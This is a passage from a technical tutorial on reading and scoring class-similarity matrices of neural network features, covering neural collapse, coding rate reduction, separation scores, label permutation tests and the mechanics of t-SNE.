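where $\nabla_w f$ lists the rate of change of the output with respect to every weight. A large value means that a training step on one input also moves the output for the other. Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, plotted this kernel for a network trained on MNIST, with 12 images per class, and the squares along the diagonal are visible.

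Seleznova and colleagues assume the blocks in their theory. Earlier measurements had found approximate blocks in trained networks, and they idealised these into exactly three values: the largest for an input with itself, a smaller one for two inputs of the same class and the smallest for inputs of different classes. They assumed the same pattern in a second kernel, which uses the gradients of the last-layer features.

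From this they derived the order in which a network trained with squared error corrects its mistakes. The error has three parts, which shrink at different rates: the average over all inputs, the deviation of each class average from it, and the deviation of each input from its class average. For ten classes of 100 inputs, with kernel values of 1 for an input with itself, 0.5 within a class and 0.1 between classes, the rates are proportional to 140.5, 40.5 and 0.5. The second part shrinks 81 times as fast as the third because training on any input in a class helps correct the class average, whereas only training on a particular input corrects that input's own deviation.

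A block-structured kernel does not by itself imply that the features collapse. The proof of collapse also assumes that the overall mean of the features is zero, and that a quantity comparing the classifier weights with the features is zero. This quantity stays constant throughout training. It doesn't have to be zero as long as its weight part and feature part are proportional, but if they aren't, a network with a block-structured kernel can't reach full collapse.

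The experiments support this. Across three network designs and three datasets, most networks with high test accuracy collapsed. Some reached comparable accuracy and almost no training error without collapsing, and the proportionality held only in the networks that collapsed. Seleznova and colleagues conclude that block structure in the kernel is more common than neural collapse. They also found that parts of neural collapse can occur separately. For example, each class can shrink to its mean while the means remain unevenly spaced, which would give uniformly bright squares on an uneven background.

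The three-value kernel is a considerable simplification because real kernel values vary widely within a block. The theory also requires classes of equal size. A kernel heatmap with clear squares is evidence about how training on one input affects others. Claiming that the features themselves group by class still requires showing the features.

### Orthogonal classes by design

A collapsed layer keeps little information about an image except its class. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* proposes an objective, maximal coding rate reduction, that separates the classes but rewards variety within each one. It uses the coding rate, an estimate of the information per input needed to record a set of feature vectors to precision ε.

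The objective is a function of the sorted Gram matrix *G* and the squares along its diagonal. For *n* inputs, a layer of *d* neurons and *n<sub>j</sub>* inputs in class *j*, whose square is *G<sub>j</sub>*, training maximises

$$\Delta R = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,G\Big) \;-\; \sum_j \frac{n_j}{2n}\log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{d}{n_j\varepsilon^2}\,G_j\Big).$$

The first term is the coding rate of all the features together, which grows as they spread over more directions. The second term is the sum of the classes' coding rates, weighted by class size. Subtracting it rewards classes that each occupy few directions. The features have a fixed scale because longer vectors alone would raise the difference.

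With enough dimensions, the best solution gives each class its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) at right angles to the others. If the precision is high enough, each class also uses every dimension it is allowed and spreads evenly over all of them except possibly one.

That spread makes the entries within a block vary. If class *j* fills *d<sub>j</sub>* dimensions evenly, its block *G<sub>j</sub>* has *d<sub>j</sub>* eigenvalues equal to *n<sub>j</sub>*/*d<sub>j</sub>*, and the rest are zero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, *n<sub>j</sub>*²/*d<sub>j</sub>*, and the block has *n<sub>j</sub>*² entries, so the average squared cosine within the class is 1/*d<sub>j</sub>*. With twelve dimensions, a typical entry is about 0.29 in size, whereas every entry in a collapsed class is 1. The feature vectors of some pairs of cats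 would be nearly parallel and others nearly perpendicular.

Reversing the sign of a feature vector leaves the objective unchanged, so half of a class could point one way along a line and half the other way. The average within-class cosine would then be close to zero even if the classes were perfectly separated. Plotting the absolute values of the cosines would make the squares visible.

Coding rate reduction and ordinary cross-entropy training produced different features on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under coding rate reduction, each class occupied around a dozen dimensions, and all the classes together occupied nearly 120 of the 128 available. The features of the network trained with cross-entropy occupied slightly more than ten dimensions in total, about as many as expected from ten collapsed classes.

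The second term of the objective is slow to compute when there are many classes. In 2022, Baek and colleagues replaced it with a variational form in which all classes share one set of directions and each class has its own weights for them. A penalty keeps this description close to the actual features. Training ran about five times faster on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and about twelve times faster on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

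Their heatmaps of training features differ sharply between the small and the large datasets:

| Dataset | Objective | Blocks in the heatmap | Training Δ*R* | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | Yes | 44.6 | 97.85% |
| | Variational | Yes | 44.2 | 97.88% |
| | Cross-entropy | – | – | 97.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | Yes | 49.4 | 89.56% |
| | Variational | Yes | 48.4 | 89.97% |
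| | Cross-entropy | – | – | 86.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | No | 226.1 | 24.21% |
| | Variational | Yes | 218.0 | 58.72% |
| | Cross-entropy | – | – | 58.40% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Original | No | 227.6 | 13.19% |
| | Variational | Yes | 231.2 | 26.65% |
| | Cross-entropy | – | – | 19.07% |

On CIFAR-100, the run without blocks scored higher on the training objective than the run with blocks. Baek and colleagues describe the run without blocks as a poor local optimum, in which the features as a whole had spread out but the classes had not become more compact. They do not identify the cause.

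The number of dimensions probably matters. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* includes a simulation with 1,000 vectors in ten classes. In 512 dimensions, random directions with random labels scored 360, more than the 338 for orthogonal classes with 30 dimensions each. In 128 dimensions, random directions scored 39, and orthogonal classes with 12 dimensions each scored 117. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the first term is large regardless of the labels.

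The CIFAR-100 runs used 500 dimensions and batches of 2,000 images, or about 20 per class. With these settings, the formula gives about 222 for random directions and 261 for perfectly orthogonal classes of five dimensions each. If the reported values are averages over batches, the run without blocks, which scored 226, barely improved on random directions. The variational run scored slightly less than random directions, yet its features had clear blocks. The objective's value is therefore a poor guide to class structure here, and the heatmap was more informative.

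The accuracies agree with the heatmaps, but the two are not independent. Under both versions of coding rate reduction, the classifier assigned each test image to the nearest class subspace, which relies on the subspaces being well separated. A different classifier might have been more accurate on the features without blocks. The Tiny ImageNet comparison is also uneven, because the original method ran for 200 passes through the data and the variational one for 2,000. However, the original objective had levelled off by the end of its 200 passes.

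A method that produces clearer blocks can also still be less accurate than ordinary training. With a better training recipe, cross-entropy reached 71.46% on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.51% for the variational method, and 48.43% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 41.89%. However, Baek and colleagues had not tuned their method carefully, and they used the best result over all passes for cross-entropy but only the final one for their own method.

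### Nested blocks for related classes

Some classes are more alike than others. Cats, for example, resemble dogs more than they resemble trucks. When related classes are side by side, a similarity matrix can show this as small squares inside larger, fainter ones, as in Alsallakh and colleagues' matrix of scene categories. Neural collapse and orthogonal subspaces don't produce this pattern, because under either one every pair of classes is equally similar.

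Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain why such a pattern can appear during training. They studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, which learns to list the properties of items. Its learning separates into independent distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles or cat versus dog. Each distinction has a strength *s*, a singular value of the table of items and properties. If the network starts with small, balanced weights, the learned part *a* of a distinction grows as

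$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a),$$

with time in units set by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first, then rapid, and it levels off at *s*. Starting from *a*₀, the network is halfway there at time ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)/(2*s*), so it learns strong distinctions first. Broad distinctions tend to be strong because many items and properties contribute to them.

Take four items: a cat, a dog, a car and a truck. One property belongs to all four, one to both animals, one to both vehicles, and each item has one of its own. The distinction between animals and vehicles has a strength of 1.73, and those between cat and dog and between car and truck have a strength of 1. From a starting value of 0.01, the network has half-learned the broad distinction at time 1.49 and the narrow ones at time 2.30. The centred cosines of the hidden features change as follows:

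| Time | Cat and dog | Cat and car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | −0.72 |
| End of training | −0.07 | −0.46 |

At the start all four items are equally far apart. Midway, the animals form one block and the vehicles another. By the end, the cat and the dog have moved apart again, though they remain closer to each other than to the vehicles.

Unlike this network, a classifier is trained on separate labels, and the label "cat" has no more in common with "dog" than with "truck". If the labels were the only influence, all the distinctions would be equally strong and there would be no nested stage. Any nesting has to come from the images, where cats and dogs look alike. Continued training towards neural collapse should weaken the nesting, since collapse spaces all the classes equally. Nested blocks are therefore most likely in networks that stopped training early and in layers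 well before the last. They are a sign that the features retain similarities between the images that the labels don't contain.

### What a uniform block can hide

Yang and colleagues tested how far the labels, rather than the images, determine a network's features. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, using only the merged labels. By the measures of Papyan and colleagues, its last-layer features collapsed to five equally spaced points.

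A network trained with airplanes and dogs merged under one label can still place airplanes closer to each other than to dogs, so the labels alone don't determine the features. Yang and colleagues measured this with a ten-by-ten heatmap of the average squared distance between the original classes. During training, the images of each original class drew together first, and the classes that shared a label drew together later. Even with no training errors left, distances within an original class were visibly smaller than distances between classes that shared a label, and the difference was still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

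To find out how much information about the original classes remained, they reduced the features of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE and divided the points into two clusters. They then trained a linear classifier on the original features, using the ten clusters as labels. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the ten original classes of the CIFAR-10 test set, about as high as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels.

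Yang and colleagues made the clustering easier by telling the algorithm to look for exactly two groups in each merged class. Someone who did not know how the classes had been merged would have had to guess that number. The classes paired under one label were also very different, such as cats and ships, and two breeds of dog might be harder to recover. Still, the result shows that features can count as collapsed by the usual measures while retaining a distinction that training never rewarded.

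The opposite experiment shows that labels can produce blocks with no basis in the images. When Yang and colleagues randomly split every class in two, the features first formed ten clusters, following the images, and later twenty, following the labels.

A similarity matrix can miss structure of this kind. Suppose the feature vectors of a merged class share a component of length 1, and that airplanes deviate from it by 0.1 in one direction and dogs by 0.1 in the opposite direction. The cosine between an airplane and a dog is then (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or 0.98, compared with about 1 for two airplanes. On a colour scale from −1 to 1, this difference is 1% of the range, so the class's square in the matrix looks uniform. But if individual images vary along that direction with a standard deviation of only 0.02, the two groups are ten standard deviations apart, and almost any clustering method will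 separate them.

One can look for such subgroups by subtracting each class's mean from its feature vectors and redrawing its square with the new cosines. In the example, the cosines between airplanes and dogs drop from 0.98 to about −1, and two smaller squares appear if the rows are ordered so that each subgroup is together. That order should come from information other than the features, such as the original labels or the source of each image.

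## Scoring the block pattern and testing it against chance

How clear a block pattern looks depends on the colour scale, so a similarity matrix also needs a numerical score. Researchers use several scores, which can lead to different conclusions about the same matrix because they measure different aspects of class structure.

### An idealised matrix

Take 500 held-out inputs, 50 from each of 10 classes, with feature vectors of length one. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.6 for any two inputs of the same class and 0.3 for any two inputs of different classes. This matrix is a sum of three simpler ones:

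$$G = 0.4\,I + 0.3\,Y + 0.3\,J .$$

*I* is the identity matrix, *J* is the matrix of all ones, and *Y* is the label matrix, which has a 1 for pairs of inputs that share a label and a 0 for all other pairs.

The eigenvalues of *G* separate the shared brightness from the class structure. An eigenvector of *G* is a list of 500 numbers, one per input, that multiplication by *G* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying by *J* scales a list of identical numbers by 500 and turns any list that sums to zero into all zeros. Multiplying by *Y* scales a list that is constant within each class by 50. If a list sums to zero within every class, multiplying it by either *J* or *Y* gives all zeros.

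| Eigenvectors | Eigenvalue | Number | What they capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every input | 0.4 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 500 = 165.4 | 1 | Brightness shared by all pairs |
| Constant within each class, zero in total | 0.4 + 0.3 × 50 = 15.4 | 9 | Differences between classes |
| Zero in total within every class | 0.4 | 490 | Differences within classes |

The eigenvalues add up to 500, as they should, because the diagonal holds 500 ones.

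### The difference between averages

The simplest score is the mean within-class similarity minus the mean between-class similarity, leaving out each input's similarity to itself:

$$\Delta = \bar s_{\text{within}} - \bar s_{\text{between}} .$$

In the example, Δ is 0.3. It has the same units as the heatmap, so it is easy to interpret, but it depends on the preprocessing. Centring these features and scaling them back to length one turns 0.6 into 0.40 and 0.3 into −0.05, which raises Δ to 0.45. Two values of Δ are therefore comparable only if the features were preprocessed in the same way.

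Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, adapted this score to compare layers of different widths. They standardise each neuron's activations, halve them, and subtract the mean distance between classes from the mean distance within classes:

$$\text{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(\bar d_{\text{within}} - \bar d_{\text{between}}\right),$$

where *D* is the number of neurons. The score uses distances, so lower values mean better separation. Shuffled labels give 0, two heavily overlapping clusters gave −0.14 and two compact ones gave −0.72. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the score was better for training images than for test images in every layer, which is a reason to compute any of these scores on held-out data.

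An average over all classes can hide large differences between pairs. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) scored each pair of CIFAR-10 classes separately on the raw images, using a statistic that should be near 0 for randomly labelled data. The scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.8, with cats and dogs among the least separated pairs. The worst pair's score is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

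### Alignment with the label matrix

Kernel-target alignment, which Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues introduced in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, compares the whole similarity matrix with the label matrix. It treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

$$A = \frac{\langle G, Y\rangle}{\|G\|\,\|Y\|} .$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Each norm in the denominator is the square root of a sum of squared entries.

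In the example, *G* and *Y* share eigenvectors, so one can compute the alignment from eigenvalues instead of 250,000 entries. The label matrix has the eigenvalue 50 ten times, once for the shared brightness and nine times for the differences between classes. The numerator is 50 × (165.4 + 9 × 15.4) = 15,200. The norm of *G* is √(165.4² + 9 × 15.4² + 490 × 0.4²), or about 172.0, and the norm of *Y* is √(10 × 50²), or about 158.1. The alignment is 15,200 / (172.0 × 158.1) = 0.56.

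That value is mediocre for a matrix with ten perfectly regular squares, and it is hard to interpret because a matrix with no class structure can score well above zero. If all 500 inputs had identical feature vectors, every entry would be 1 and the alignment would be 1/√10, or 0.32.

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, centre both matrices first. They subtract each row's mean and each column's mean from every entry and add back the overall mean. This has the same effect as subtracting the average feature vector from every feature vector before taking inner products, without rescaling to length one afterwards. In the example it removes the eigenvalue of 165.4 from *G* and one of the ten eigenvalues of 50 from *Y*, which leaves

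$$\frac{9 \times 15.4 \times 50}{\sqrt{9 \times 15.4^2 + 490 \times 0.4^2}\;\sqrt{9 \times 50^2}} = \frac{6930}{47.0 \times 150} = 0.98 .$$

The two results differ so much because the shared brightness accounts for 93% of the squared norm of *G* but only 10% of the squared norm of *Y*. Before centring, the score mostly reflects this mismatch, which is unrelated to how the inputs group. After centring, the differences between classes account for 96% of the squared norm of *G*.

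Cortes and colleagues give a two-class example with the same problem. All points of one class lie at (−1, 0), all points of the other lie at (1, 0), and the similarity of two points is their inner product plus 1. Although the classes are clearly separated, the plain alignment is only 0.71 when they are equal in size. The centred alignment is 1 for any class sizes. Cortes and colleagues also compared each version with the accuracy of prediction methods built on different similarity matrices. On the Splice dataset, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the centred alignment and −0.45 with the plain one. On the other four datasets, the plain version did nearly as well or somewhat worse, so centring doesn't always matter this much, but it is a safer default.

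Centred alignment also has a drawback, because squaring the eigenvalues gives small ones little weight even when there are many of them. The 490 within-class eigenvalues add up to 196, more than the 138.6 for the differences between classes, yet they supply only 4% of the squared norm. A value of 0.98 therefore means that the strongest patterns in the centred matrix follow the labels, but inputs of the same class may still differ noticeably.

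### Variance ratios

Variance ratios measure how tight the classes are. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, use

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where both terms are average cosine distances (one minus the cosine) and include each input's distance of zero to itself. In the example they are 0.392 and 0.669, so *R*² is 0.41. For classes of equal size, this is the share of the features' total variance that lies between the classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe *R*² as equivalent to centred alignment for such data, but 0.41 and 0.98 are clearly different numbers. *R*² compares sums of eigenvalues, 138.6 out of 334.6, whereas the normalised alignment compares sums of their squares.

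Work on neural collapse mostly uses ratios in which lower means tighter. With *W* again for the spread within classes and *B* for the spread of the class means, the example has *W*/*B* = 0.392/0.277 = 1.41. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define a version for a single pair of classes, the class-distance normalized variance:

$$V_{12} = \frac{\text{Var}_1 + \text{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2} .$$

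Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means. In the example, *V* is 0.64 for every pair. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), a later paper by the same three researchers, points out that most other ratios are global. Two classes with nearly the same mean barely affect *W*/*B* if the other eight are far apart, but *V* for that pair becomes very large.

The ratio in Papyan and colleagues' definition of neural collapse is easier to misread. As Kothapalli (2022) writes it in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the subject, it is

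$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where Σ<sub>*W*</sub> describes the spread within classes in every direction, Σ<sub>*B*</sub> describes the spread of the class means, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which divides by the spread of the means where there is some and gives zero everywhere else. Within-class spread therefore counts only along directions in which the class means differ. In the example all the within-class spread lies in other directions, so NC1 is exactly 0, the value for full collapse, even though two inputs of the same class have a cosine of only 0.6. A more realistic layer of 512 neurons, with the same *W* and *B* but the within-class spread even over all directions, would have an NC1 of about 0.02. A small NC1 is good evidence that the classes are easy to tell apart, but it can't replace *W*/*B* as evidence that they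 have shrunk.

NC1 also does not measure how evenly the class means are spaced. Kothapalli gives a second measure for that, NC2. It compares the matrix of cosines between the centred class means with the ideal matrix, and is 0 when the two match.

A higher *R*² does not generally mean a better network. Kornblith and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using nine different losses. Cross-entropy gave an *R*² of 0.349 and squared error gave 0.845, but their accuracies were almost the same, at 77.0% and 77.2%. When a new linear classifier used the features to identify car models, accuracy was 60.3% for cross-entropy and only 15.3% for squared error. The tighter classes hurt accuracy because features that discard the differences within the class "sports car" are little help in telling one sports car from another. Across the losses, *R*² and average accuracy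 on new tasks had a rank correlation of −0.93.

### Silhouettes, neighbours and linear classifiers

The silhouette score compares each input's own class with the nearest other class. Let *a* be the input's mean distance to the other members of its class, and *b* its mean distance to the members of whichever other class is closest on average. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

averaged over all inputs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that an input is closer to another class than to its own. With cosine distance the example has *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.7, so *s* is 0.43. With straight-line distance it is only 0.24, so a reported silhouette needs its distance measure. Because *b* refers to the closest class, the silhouette notices a class that overlaps with just one neighbour, which Δ may average away. It penalises a class made of two tight, distant groups, like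 the bags with raised and lowered handles, even if no other class is nearby. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) computed it with cosine distance for a set of pretrained networks and found that it rose with ImageNet accuracy, and so added little information to the accuracy itself.

Nearest-neighbour label agreement is the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour has the same label. *Ranking and Rejecting of Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks in Transfer Learning* (2020) calls it the separation index and uses it to choose among trained networks. One can also average over several neighbours, as Rauber and colleagues did with six. In the example the agreement is 1, because every within-class similarity exceeds every between-class one. It would still be 1 if the within-class similarities were all 0.301 and the between-class ones all 0.300, so the score doesn't measure the size of the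 gap. Near-duplicates inflate the score. If the data contain consecutive frames of the same videos, each frame's nearest neighbour is probably the next frame, whatever the network has learned about the class.

The chance value depends on the class sizes. *An unsupervised transfer learning algorithm for sleep monitoring* (2019) gives a value of about 0.5 for two classes that the features don't separate at all, but this assumes the classes are equal in size. The chance value is about 0.10 for ten equal classes, and 0.82 for two classes if one has 90% of the inputs.

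To score features with a linear classifier, one keeps the network fixed, trains the classifier on the features of some inputs and measures its accuracy on others. Separate test inputs are essential because, in a layer of 512 neurons, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on 500 inputs perfectly, even random ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that the capacity of such classifiers affects what their accuracy means.

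Accuracy measures whether the labels are recoverable, which is a weaker property than grouping. Stretching the feature space a thousandfold in one direction can ruin every block in the cosine matrix, but it leaves the best possible linear accuracy unchanged. With the car features from cross-entropy training, a linear classifier identified 60.3% of the cars correctly and a nearest-neighbour classifier only 28.9%. Conversely, classes can have a high separation index without being linearly separable. *Ranking and Rejecting of Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks in Transfer Learning* treats an index near 1 as a sign that flat boundaries fit between the classes. But if class A has tight clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B has them at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the index is 1, yet no straight line classifies more than three of the four clusters correctly.

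Accuracy can also make a small class look better separated than it is. Wei and colleagues propose a stricter score, based on a flat boundary that keeps every member of the class on one side with as few other inputs as possible. The score is 1 minus the ratio of those other inputs to the size of the class. If five of the 450 other inputs in the example had to fall on the same side as the 50 class members, the score would be 0.90, while the boundary's accuracy would be 99%.

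Schilling and colleagues object that adding a classifier disturbs the network, so the classifier's accuracy is no longer a property of the layer. This is true if the layer's weights keep changing while the classifier trains. The objection is weaker when the features are fixed, though the accuracy still depends on the kind of classifier and how it was trained.

### Classes that fill subspaces

Δ can be 0 even when the classes are perfectly separated. Suppose each of ten classes has its own 10-dimensional subspace at right angles to the others, as training with coding rate reduction is meant to produce. Suppose also that each class's feature vectors are spread evenly over all directions in its subspace. Two inputs from different classes then have a cosine of exactly 0. Within a class, positive and negative cosines cancel, so their average is also 0, and Δ is 0.

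Squaring the cosines before averaging reveals the structure. The earlier formula gives an average squared cosine within a class of 1 divided by the number of dimensions, or 0.1 here. The squared cosines between classes remain 0.

Most of the other scores fail here too, because they rely on class means and all ten means lie close to the origin. A linear classifier can't exceed 55% accuracy, for a different reason. It gives each class a score *w*·*x* + *b* for the feature vector *x* and chooses the highest. To get both *x* and −*x* right, the correct class must have a larger constant *b* than every other class, since adding the two conditions cancels everything else. Only one class can have the largest constant, so the other nine can get at most half of their inputs right. Nearest neighbours work well, because some of the 49 other inputs in an input's class almost certainly have a positive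 cosine with it, while every input from another class has a cosine of 0.

The table compares the scores for the idealised matrix, for this subspace example with 50 random inputs per class, and for a matrix without class structure in which every pair has a cosine of 0.33.

| Score | Idealised matrix | Separate subspaces | No class structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Δ with squared cosines | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0 |
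| Plain alignment | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Centred alignment | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| *R*² | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *V* (lower is tighter) | 0.64 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Silhouette, cosine distance | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Linear accuracy, new inputs | 1 | 0.55 at most | 0.10 |

### The label permutation test

Even random labels produce some contrast in a finite sample, and a label permutation test measures how much. It tests the null hypothesis that the data and the labels "are independent" (*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, 2017).

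1. Choose one score and the preprocessing before looking at the results.
2. Compute the score with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels among the inputs, keeping the features and the class sizes as they are, and compute the score again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

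Adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible ones. Without it, a test could return a p-value of zero, which would imply more certainty than any finite number of shuffles can provide. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) cites an article by Phipson and Smyth titled "Permutation p-values should never be zero".

With very few inputs, you can test every possible labelling instead. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) notes that the p-value then can't be below 1 divided by the number of labellings. The earlier four-point example has six labellings, and swapping the names A and B doesn't change the score, so its p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. Its two bright squares are perfectly clear, but four inputs are too few to rule out chance.

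When the score is a linear classifier's accuracy, the test requires training a new classifier after every shuffle of the labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that shuffling before training tests whether any classifier that beats chance could be learned, whereas shuffling only the test labels tests whether one particular classifier beats chance.

Shuffling must also account for groups in the data. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) found that when examples came in batches, shuffling labels across all batches gave invalid p-values, while shuffling within each batch gave valid ones. If photographs of every class come from several hospitals, one should therefore shuffle labels within each hospital. If the inputs are video frames and all frames of a video share a label, one should shuffle labels between whole videos, much as *Beyond Perfect Scores*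 shuffles labels between groups of data that it calls buckets.

### Why pairs are not independent observations

An ordinary t-test is unsuitable for comparing the 12,250 within-class similarities with the 112,500 between-class ones, because it assumes independent observations. The 500 inputs form 124,750 pairs, and each input appears in 499 of them, so one blurred photograph can lower 499 similarities at once.

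Suppose each similarity is a constant plus one random contribution from each of the two inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per input. For a class of 50, the average of the 1,225 within-class similarities has a standard error of 0.028. Treating the pairs as independent gives 0.004, which is too small by a factor of seven because pairs that share an input are correlated.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, raise the same concern about a regression on pairwise similarities, since two pairs that share an input may have correlated errors. Their statistical tests supported independence, but they ran those tests after subtracting the effect of similarity between the raw inputs, so the result doesn't carry over to the similarities themselves. The permutation test avoids the problem because it shuffles the labels of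 inputs, so all 499 pairs that include a given input change together.

### Significance and size

A valid test can still detect differences too small to matter. If the feature vectors are random directions in 512 dimensions, and there are 500 inputs in ten classes, shuffling the labels gives values of Δ that scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.0004. A Δ of 0.002 is then nearly five standard deviations above chance, but it is only a thousandth of a colour scale from −1 to 1, too small to see in the heatmap. With 9,999 shuffles, its p-value would almost certainly be 0.0001, the same as for the idealised matrix, whose Δ is 150 times as large.

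The scatter is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so with 5,000 inputs a Δ of 0.0002 would be just as significant. In simulations from *A Statistical Approach to Set Classification by Feature Selection* (2014), another permutation test also detected a difference of fixed size more often as the sample grew. Real features are rarely completely unrelated to the labels. Photographs of ships, for example, contain more blue than photographs of frogs. Almost any layer of any network will therefore pass the test if there are enough inputs.

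Untrained networks can also pass this test. The three random layers described earlier gave a within-class similarity of 0.87 and a between-class similarity of 0.71, and no realistic number of label shuffles would produce a Δ as large as their 0.16. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the features group by label, but not that training produced the grouping. The difference between the trained network's score and that of a baseline, such as an untrained copy, is a better measure of the effect of training.

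Shuffling labels on a single network cannot show how much the score varies between training runs, so it also helps to repeat the training. Kornblith and colleagues trained eight networks with each loss and reported an uncertainty of at most 0.0006 in the average *R*². The gap between cross-entropy and the loss with the next-lowest *R*² is 0.07, more than a hundred times that uncertainty.

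## Making the t-SNE plot

A t-SNE plot starts from the same feature vectors as the similarity matrix but has more settings. The method turns distances between feature vectors into affinities, which are high for near neighbours and close to zero for most other pairs. It then moves dots in two dimensions until their affinities match those between the feature vectors as closely as possible.

### Affinities between feature vectors

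Imagine drawing a random neighbour for the feature vector $x_i$, with chances that fall off with distance along a normal (Gaussian) curve centred on $x_i$. Van der Maaten and Hinton define the affinity of $x_i$ for $x_j$ as the probability of drawing $x_j$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

The bandwidth σ<sub>*i*</sub> is the width of the curve. Suppose there are only three other points, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, and the bandwidth is 1. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. Dividing each by their sum, 0.753, gives affinities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The nearest point gets four fifths of the total, although the farthest point is only three times as far away as the nearest.

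Users set the bandwidth indirectly, through the perplexity:

$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i} .$$

In the example *H* is 0.79, so the perplexity is about 1.7. Perplexity is a smooth count of neighbours. Three equal affinities would give a perplexity of 3, and a single affinity of 1 would give 1. A bandwidth of 2 changes the affinities to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 and raises the perplexity to 2.8.

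The user picks one perplexity for the whole plot, and the software searches for the bandwidth that produces it at each point. The resulting curves are narrower for points in crowded regions than for isolated points. In the example, the search for a perplexity of 2 would stop at a bandwidth of about 1.16. If the three squared distances were all 100 times larger, the bandwidth would be ten times larger and the affinities would be the same.

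The affinity of $x_i$ for $x_j$ usually differs from that of $x_j$ for $x_i$, so t-SNE averages the two and scales the result so that all *n* points together sum to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n} .$$

This also helps with outliers. Other points may have almost no affinity for an outlier, but the outlier's own affinities still add up to 1 before averaging, so it has enough influence on the result to get a well-defined position.

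### Moving the dots

t-SNE also computes affinities between the dots on the page, but a Gaussian curve works badly for these because of what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4, so a page has far too little room for all the points at a moderate distance from a given point. t-SNE's predecessor, SNE, used Gaussian curves on the page too, and many weak attractions between such points pulled the dots towards the centre and closed the gaps between clusters.

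t-SNE replaces the Gaussian on the page with a curve that falls off more slowly, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. It gives the dots at positions $y_i$ and $y_j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, and their affinity $q_{ij}$ is that weight as a share of the total over all pairs:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l} w_{kl}} .$$

Under SNE's curve, the affinity drops to half its maximum at a distance of 0.83 and to a hundredth at 2.1. Under t-SNE's curve, these distances are 1 and 9.9. Close neighbours can stay close, while moderately dissimilar points can sit more than four times as far apart as under SNE. This curve partly causes the wide gaps in t-SNE plots, which is one reason distances between clusters are unreliable.

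The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

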